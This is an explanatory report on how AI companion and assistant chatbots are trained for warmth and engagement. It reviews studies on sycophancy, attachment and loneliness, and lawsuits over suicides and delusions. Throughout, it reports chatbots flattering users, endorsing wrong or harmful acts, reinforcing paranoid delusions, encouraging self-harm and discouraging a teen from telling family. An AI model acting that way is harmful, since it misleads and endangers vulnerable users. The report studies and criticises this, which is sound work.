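Most of the features that keep users attached to a companion take effect before they try to leave. Apps give the character a stable personality and a memory, have it express affection, send users unsolicited content, and charge for closer contact. Few companies publish tests of individual features, so some of the links drawn below between features and particular metrics are inferences.

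A persistent persona probably makes users more likely to return, because it gives them someone to return to. Meta had annotators mildly provoke its characters to test whether they would stay in role, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions. But a character written to adore the user has little room to disagree with them. Users who grow attached to a persona can also be hurt when the company changes the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend.

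Memory should help an app keep its users, because a rival app would start out knowing nothing about them. Character.AI has promoted a model with better memory, and in 2026 it introduced Lorebook, which lets a character's creator attach backstories and places that carry over between chats, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. Shared history helps make a relationship feel real, but it makes the relationship harder to give up. Personal details can also make a model more agreeable, as Jain and colleagues found when they gave some models a profile of the user.

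Declared affection is meant to lengthen conversations and bring people back. In the goodbye experiment, Jessie's claim to exist solely for the user was among the least effective lines at keeping people in the conversation, and it put many of them off. That may be because they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues accept that guilt and obligation could influence people more in a long relationship. A user who comes to feel responsible for a character's happiness may put off seeing friends or going to bed, which is one way emotional dependence could develop.

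Unprompted messages and pictures give people a reason to respond when they hadn't planned to. Meta first let users ask its characters for images, which raised the regularity of use by 1.7%. It then let the characters send images without being asked. The version with this change gained a further 2.1%, though it included other improvements. These images arrived during a conversation, but a notification from a character can start one, which would raise the daily return rate most directly. Notifications are most harmful to someone who is trying to cut down, because the app can interrupt them while they are succeeding.

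Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and all three bring in more when people use the app more. Character.AI has a free version with advertisements and a subscription that includes voice calls and unlimited conversations. Sacra's *Character.AI*, a profile written for investors, describes heavy users reaching the limits of the free version and upgrading. In July 2026, Chai, with a staff of about 15, reported annual revenue of more than $100 million. Charging for closeness to a character is not harmful in itself, but the people who have come to depend on one are the least able to refuse a higher price, and the company can withdraw what they are paying for.

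### Replika and OpenAI

Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend, ran into this problem before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 it was using OpenAI's language model. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual conversations were common. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at Replika more closely.

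Signs of dependence appeared when Replika started charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reports that distressed users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Their posts don't show that Replika caused these problems, and some people may have found real comfort in it. But the reaction to the paywall revealed a degree of reliance that usage figures could not have shown.

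Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, was alarmed that people were relying on a model not trained to give therapy. When Krueger asked it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and others thought letting Replika use the technology was risky, while some colleagues held that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

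Both sides had a point. Adults have a right to choose odd or unhealthy relationships, but that right carries less weight when the other party is a product whose owner profits from keeping them attached. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The ban addressed the sexual material but not the broader question of whether companies should build products that people come to depend on.

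Replika later removed erotic role-play from its app, and De Freitas and colleagues recount that users described something like grief. OpenAI has since moved in the opposite direction, announcing in autumn 2025 that it planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect users' wellbeing.

### Training for warmth

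Companion apps need characters that seem warm, and makers of general assistants now want this too. Lambert notes, for example, that Anthropic made the model's character a separate stage of training with Claude 3 in 2024. Warmth can affect the substance of a model's answers, because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship and models learn from what people write. Developers have tended to treat warmth as only a matter of style.

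In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether the same thing happens in chatbots. They had replies from real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies, and compared the warm and original models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge.

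The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, or about 60% relative to the original error rates, and the largest was 8.6 points, on medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew when the researchers added something personal to the question:

- When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points.
- When the user stated a wrong belief, it was 11 points.
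- When the user stated a wrong belief and expressed an emotion, it was 12.1 points.

People often talk to companion apps under these conditions. A sad user with a mistaken idea about their medication needs a correct answer more than most users do, but a warm model would be less likely to give one.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models were as good at mathematics and refused harmful requests as often as before, so the training had not simply damaged them. Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm, with no extra training, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

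The "warm" rewritten replies included validating language as well as friendliness and empathy, so the models may have learned some of their agreeableness directly from the examples. If so, a developer might be able to keep the friendly tone and leave out the validation, but the study did not separate the effects of the two.

The seventh version of the model behind Meta's characters solved 50.5% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68% for the Llama model it came from, and it also did worse at coding and general knowledge. Nie and colleagues trained it mainly for engagement, not for top scores on such tests. Over the project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became less common. The team did not report whether the characters also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

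The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used no ratings, clicks or usage data, and stresses that training a persona was enough to make the models less truthful. A companion company could therefore stop using engagement as a reward and still have a sycophantic product, because it had trained the model to always be kind.

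## What experiments show about flattery, attachment and wellbeing

A single conversation with a flattering chatbot can leave people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise. Trials lasting several weeks show that people can become more attached to a warm, friendly model without feeling any better. The evidence on loneliness is mixed and depends partly on what researchers compare chatbot use with. Heavy users report more loneliness and emotional dependence than light users, but nobody has established how much of the difference chatbots cause.

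### Advice after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models took the user's side in response to three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model then judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

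On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. These rates exclude the many replies that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 replies to the 3,027 requests for advice counted. Users would therefore get outright endorsement less often than the rates suggest.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or disapproved. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. That experiment's sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows the estimated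 effect of sycophantic advice, compared with disapproving advice, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Rated quality of advice | Would return for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, advice labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
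| Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, probably because people had already made up their minds about them, but participants were still about 10% less willing to make amends after sycophantic advice. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read or heard disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

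Neither a warm tone nor the label "AI" significantly changed how far the advice swayed people, although participants trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it. A disclaimer that advice comes from an AI therefore seems like a weak remedy.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Part of each effect may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The researchers also measured what people intended straight after the advice and did not check whether they later made peace. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have owed no apology. The results show that a sycophantic model can shift people's moral judgement of their own conduct. The imagined quarrels, where outsiders agreed on who was wrong, give the best reason to think that the shift is often for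 the worse.

### What a developer would learn from these ratings

In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic adviser higher on quality and were more willing to return to it. A reward model trained on these ratings would have favoured that adviser, and an A/B test probably would have too, but neither would have recorded that a user had decided not to apologise.

Users are also poorly placed to correct the feedback signal, because they have every reason to give a thumbs-up to flattery they mistake for impartial advice. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were swayed more. According to Stanford University (2026), one reason users miss the flattery is that the models rarely told them they were right and usually expressed approval in neutral, academic language. When a user asked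 about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, one model replied that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy. Their experiments support the narrower claim that people prefer an adviser who backs them to one who tells them off. The study did not include a tactful adviser who raised the other person's side without condemning the user, and such an adviser might get better ratings.

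### How much agreement is normal?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Strangers voting on a forum may be harsher than a friend. Meng remarked that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Meng also warned that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic and be harder to use.

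In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as impartial, and they got similar results with paid crowdworkers. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than the models did.

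Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure, which would change with a different group of people, but it doesn't affect the three experiments, which compared two kinds of advice with each other. The concern about empathy is harder to dismiss. Tone made no difference to people's judgements of the quarrel, so a developer could in principle keep the warmth and remove the endorsement, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results with warm models suggest that this may be hard in practice.

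### ChatGPT's heaviest users

Cheng and colleagues studied one conversation per person, while OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied use over weeks and months, in research that OpenAI began in autumn 2024. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the rest came from a random sample. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but most people in both groups did neither. The survey was an optional pop-up, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer.

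The conversations showed more variation than the survey. The researchers had a language model label more than three million conversations for signs such as seeking support, expressing affection or depending on the model, and no person read them. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed a given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. It appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Some users showed more of these signs over time and others fewer. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives had caused the changes.

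### A month-long trial

Randomized experiments can estimate what would have happened to the same people with a different chatbot, which usage records can't show. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with life.

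In the randomised part of the trial, neither the chatbot version nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Many summaries report otherwise because the paper, as Fang and colleagues first released it in March 2025, described several differences. For example, voice users appeared less lonely and less dependent than text users after an adjustment for how long they had used the chatbot. But the chatbot version affected how long people used it, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create differences that the treatment did not cause, so the revised finding of no significant effects is more reliable.

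Participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer had worse results on all four measures, whichever version they had. The researchers took account of each person's earlier scores, which rules out that heavy users were simply lonelier from the start. They could not rule out that events during the month caused both the heavier use and the worse results. Someone going through a divorce, for example, might talk to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier. The researchers also did not measure dependence and problematic use until participants had used ChatGPT for a week, so they missed any change in that week.

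Most participants were not seriously dependent on ChatGPT. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required. Only a few used it for much longer, up to 28 minutes a day.

Loneliness fell slightly over the month across the whole group, and so did contact with other people. Every participant used ChatGPT, so neither change is strong evidence of its effects. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could have produced the same pattern.

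### When liking fades and attachment grows

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that changed the model's personality directly. The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that made its replies more "relationship-seeking". Adding the pattern made the model joke, claim feelings and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five strengths of the pattern, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking.

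Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were again randomly assigned, half to discuss emotional and personal subjects and half to debate British politics. About 90% finished the trial, so dropouts are a much smaller problem than in the ChatGPT study. The table shows how ratings of the relationship-seeking models differed from those of the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month on 100-point scales.

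| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

The relationship-seeking models' lead in engagement shrank over time, which the averages don't show. After the first conversation, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the formal models. By the twentieth, the gap was four points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking models and warmed to the formal ones. A developer who collected approval ratings only from first conversations would greatly overestimate how much people would enjoy a relationship-seeking model later on.

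But the friendly models were still slightly ahead at the end. Asking users for their opinion later would therefore reduce this bias without reversing it, which is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week across all the models, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones, although much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Over the same period, they felt less and less understood. At the end of the month, 44% said an optional goodbye to their model. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to a model only once.

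Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, because people with addictions can want a thing more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern of rising wanting and falling enjoyment in 23% of participants. They estimate that one more person will develop it for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. The pattern is a trend in people's ratings over four weeks, not a diagnosis of dependence. Still, in a product with hundreds of millions of users, a harm that affected even one user in 100 would affect millions of people.

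Wellbeing did not follow either trend. People felt a little better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this benefit also shrank over the month. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. Loneliness and social connection did not differ significantly either. People who had discussed emotional subjects ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to a model only once, the political group had improved and the emotional group was no worse off. People in the emotional group may therefore have missed a benefit they could have had elsewhere. This last comparison was not randomised.

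Models with relationship-seeking at half the maximum strength scored highest for engagement and attachment, while the strongest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 on the scale, close to the most attractive level of 0.5. Developers who follow users' ratings would probably end up near that level.

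It is less clear how much of the effect comes from sycophancy. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy rose from 37% at the most formal setting the researchers tried to 89% at the friendliest, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of settings. Friendliness, claims of feelings and agreement all increased together, so the trial can't show which of them people became attached to.

### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

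Makers of companion apps often claim that their products relieve loneliness, and some evidence supports this. Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people felt less lonely after using a chatbot, even for a short time. Kirk and colleagues' participants also felt better just after their conversations, at least at first. These short-term benefits are real to the people who feel them, but it is more important to know whether they last and whether something else would have worked as well.

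Trials that compare a chatbot with another activity have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported that it had more influence on how they interacted with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

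That last result tempers alarm about companion apps, since it suggests that most people asked to try one do not get hooked. But study volunteers who are randomly assigned a companion differ from people who seek one out. With fewer than 200 participants, the trial could also have missed a modest effect in either direction.

A chatbot built for therapy may do better. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, which its developers trained on simulated therapy sessions written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. The developers enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating and gave 106 of them access, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for four more. The magazine called the results promising. Therabot offers empathy and validation, as companion apps do, but adds exercises aimed at a clinical problem. Evidence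 that it helps people would therefore be a weak basis for judging a chatbot trained to keep them talking.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (effect −0.10, p = 0.03). Two weeks after they resumed using AI, the difference was somewhat larger (−0.16, p = 0.02). The 14-day group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

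Most participants (84%) said they had used AI most often for productivity. Some explained that without it they had asked other people for help. If this is right, a chatbot can reduce human contact just by being useful, even without flattery or romance. Users would have no reason to give those useful answers a thumbs-down.

The effects in this experiment were small and only moderately certain. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have reported feeling more sociable because they expected to. Still, the experiment included a group that went without a chatbot, which the ChatGPT trial lacked.

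### Following users for longer

Nobody has run a randomised trial of companion use that lasts for years, so the longer-term evidence comes from following people who chose to use these products. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which the researchers link to less interaction with other people. Only 439 users answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but adjustment cannot fully make up for losing almost two-thirds of the sample, since users doing very well or very badly may have been the least likely to reply.

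Other observational work suggests that people with the least support are most at risk. Stanford researchers who studied Character.AI users found that AI companions may reinforce loneliness in people with small social networks, according to ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of companion users' social media posts that found signs of both comfort and growing distress.

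The largest recent survey is a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the others. However, about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people with an AI companion also have friends.

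The survey shows that a disproportionate number of AI companion users are lonely, so a design that takes advantage of loneliness would reach many of the people it could hurt. The survey can't show whether AI companions make young people lonely or lonely young people turn to AI companions. Both could be true and reinforce each other. A third factor, such as moving to a new town, could also lead to both loneliness and companion use.

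### Why trials miss rare, severe harm

None of these studies was large enough to measure the effect of chatbots on rare events such as psychosis or suicide. Suppose, for illustration, that a sycophantic model causes a severe crisis in one user in 10,000 each month, or 50,000 people among 500 million users. A month-long trial that gave the model to 2,000 people would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of these crises, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had caused it. If one person in 10,000 would have a crisis without the model and the model doubled the risk, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

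Average scores can miss rare harms. If the model worsened the emotional health of one person in 500 by two standard deviations, the average would move by only 0.004 standard deviations, and Kirk and colleagues' margin of error was more than ten times as large. Their finding of no average effect on emotional health is good evidence against widespread serious harm over four weeks, but it does not rule out severe harm to a few people.

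The people most at risk are the least likely to appear in the results. More than 60% of people who joined the ChatGPT trial did not complete it, and someone in a crisis has little reason to keep filling in questionnaires. Participants in these trials typically talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, while the heaviest users of a commercial product may talk to it for hours. Researchers also have a duty to protect participants, so Kirk and colleagues provided a button to report harm and monitored participants' welfare throughout. People used the button only for technical problems. This is reassuring about the trial, but people use companion apps under different conditions, including late at night.

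Trials can still test the individual steps by which a severe case might develop. They have shown that validation makes people more sure of themselves, that attachment can grow while enjoyment fades, and that people often fail to recognise flattery. Average results can't show whether these steps led to a particular person's breakdown; that requires examining the person's history and conversations.

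Only the companies have enough users to study rare harms by experiment, and they already give different models to large random groups in A/B tests. They could compare those groups on signs of crisis as well as on return visits. Phang and colleagues argue that users should give informed consent to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, particularly one that looks for harm. This is reasonable, but it would shrink the sample and leave out many of the people it is most important to include.

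## Reports of harm to vulnerable users and the lawsuits that followed

Trials are too small and too short to detect rare, severe harm, so most of the evidence about it comes from individual cases. Families, journalists and state officials have described people who became delusional, withdrew from others or died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. To link such a case to approval feedback, an investigator would have to show that the model validated something harmful, that training on approval or engagement made this more likely, and that the validation affected what the person did next. Chat logs can often show the validation, but evidence about training seldom becomes public, and the effect on the person is usually disputed.

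Much of the detail about these cases comes from legal complaints, which set out what one side hopes to prove. Lawyers quote the most damaging messages from conversations that may have lasted for months, and courts have not yet tested most of these accounts.

### Companion apps

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his conversations with one of the app's characters had contributed to his death, as Oberoi recounts in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026). She also sued Google, which rehired two of Character.AI's founders in August 2024.

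Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive the chatbot's output, and that product liability law did not cover the app because it was a service. In 2025 the judge let much of the case go ahead. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features, and was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app had contributed to the boy's death.

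In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not disclose. The settlement left the legal questions for other courts and meant that no trial would examine how Character.AI had trained its characters.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, and in October 2026 released passages blacked out in the original complaint. Oberoi describes several exchanges from 2025. In one, a character insulted a user who was worried about their weight and encouraged dangerous dieting. In another, a user mentioned thinking about self-harm and the character encouraged it. A third user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report a character that had mocked them as mentally ill and urged them to end their life. Kentucky alleges that some of the users were children but does not give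 their ages, and the circumstances of the conversations remain unclear.

Sycophancy is a poor explanation for most of these replies. The character that encouraged self-harm went along with an idea the user already had, but the other two were abusive, and few people would give an insult a thumbs-up. An engagement metric could still have rewarded the abuse, since angry people sometimes keep replying, as they did in the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. A character may also be cruel because its creator wrote it that way. If the passages are accurate, they document dangerous replies and at least one warning to the company, but not what caused the replies.

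Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users who mention self-harm or are in crisis. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. That is mildly reassuring, although one journalist would probably miss a rare failure.

### Suicide and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died on 11 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical help in its final messages. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which draws on his parents' August 2025 complaint, quotes ChatGPT as saying it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings". If the quotations are accurate, they clearly show ChatGPT validating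 his feelings.

In its answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was to blame and argued that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). After his parents sued, however, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This could explain why the hotline suggestions were not enough, but it is a different fault from rewarding flattery.

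Nothing published about the case shows how much training on user approval shaped the replies Adam received. HH, the update OpenAI later withdrew, played no part because it was released about two weeks after he died. He had been using earlier versions of GPT-4o, probably including GG, the March version that Altman also called sycophantic. GG's general reputation for sycophancy makes a connection plausible, but only OpenAI could test it, for example by giving the same conversations to models trained with and without user ratings.

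Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) gives the family's account of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. He began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. After he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT allegedly took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence without being asked. In late March 2026, he told it that he was thinking about suicide. His family alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers.

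Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The conversations seem to have kept returning to one theme, but it is unclear from the count whether Mathias or ChatGPT was steering them.

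Sycophancy usually means going along with what a user already thinks, so a test for excessive agreement might not have caught the problem if ChatGPT introduced the ideas, as the family alleges. A model rewarded for keeping people talking could still learn to introduce such ideas, but the public evidence does not show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT that way. The conversations took place months after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, so if the family's account is right, making the default model less validating did not remove the danger.

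### Reinforced delusions

The most detailed public record of a chatbot reinforcing a delusion comes from Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Toronto who recovered and could challenge it. Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. According to the Florida Attorney General, it told him that he had found a way to break modern cryptography and should alert government agencies. When the agencies did not reply, it suggested that one of them was probably watching him. Brooks repeatedly asked whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT once assured him, "you're not hallucinating this." It acknowledged that it had made everything up only after Brooks had worked this out himself.

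Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Brooks's chat logs. According to the Florida complaint, Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Some of the agreement may have concerned routine points, so it wasn't necessarily all sycophantic. But ChatGPT also reassured Brooks when he directly asked whether he was mistaken, which is much harder to defend.

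Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, in one of seven suits filed together. He alleges that he had used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years before it changed without warning and drew him into a mental health crisis, and that he had no previous mental illness. OpenAI called the situations in the suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings (Fortune, 2025). Because Brooks had used ChatGPT normally for so long, his case allows a comparison of the same person before and after the change. The comparison suggests that something about the product mattered, but a new memory feature, longer conversations or events in his own life could also have contributed.

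Delusions can also put other people at risk. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, according to police. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). The Florida Attorney General quotes messages in which ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy to suspect his mother of poisoning him. When she was annoyed that he had switched off a printer, ChatGPT compared her reaction to that of "someone protecting a surveillance asset".

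These messages treat the delusion as true and add new evidence for it. But the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions, which leaves open how severe they were before he shared them. Nobody can know what he would have done if ChatGPT had questioned them.

A previous diagnosis makes this problem still harder. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, July 2026) reports a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and then a suicide attempt. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, his central claim is that ChatGPT lacked safeguards and drew him further into the intense delusions he described to it. Mania can begin without a chatbot, and it can lead someone to talk to one for hours. His conversations could show whether ChatGPT made the delusions more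 elaborate, but a court would also need his medical history to judge whether ChatGPT made the episode worse.

The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and, according to the Florida complaint, found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is a weak measure of sycophancy, because the chatbot should agree to many requests. The Anthropic study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is more informative. Where it found a risk of false beliefs, Claude had usually validated something the user already thought. This pattern fits the allegations about Soelberg better than those about Habib.

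### Isolation from other people

Some of the most troubling messages quoted in these lawsuits discouraged people from turning to their families. According to the Florida complaint, Adam Raine told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, writing, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." An ordinary sycophantic reply would have endorsed his wish to be found, but this one discouraged it and presented the chatbot as a substitute for the people who could have helped.

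McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. They allege that GPT-4o made their son dependent on ChatGPT and isolated him from other people. The Florida Attorney General quotes ChatGPT as telling him shortly before his death, "I'm not here to stop you." Chat logs can show that a model failed to direct a user to other people for help, but not how many friends Shamblin had stopped seeing or whether he had withdrawn from them before he began confiding in ChatGPT.

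Chatbots have sometimes endorsed isolation in tests with invented users. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, presented a range of chatbots with proposals from fictional teenagers in distress. According to the Florida complaint, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact 90% of the time, and supported dropping out of school 40% of the time.

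A Drexel University study of online posts by real teenagers found that they described relying on chatbots in ways that disrupted their sleep, schoolwork and relationships. It also found all six signs that psychologists use to identify behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. The posts help show what emotional dependence feels like, but people who post about a problem are not a representative sample. The Florida Attorney General cites the study as evidence about chatbots "such as ChatGPT", although its title refers to companion chatbots.

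### How common are these crises?

One of the first signs of trouble came in March 2025, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not then searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It therefore had no good count of crises while the sycophantic versions of GPT-4o were in use.

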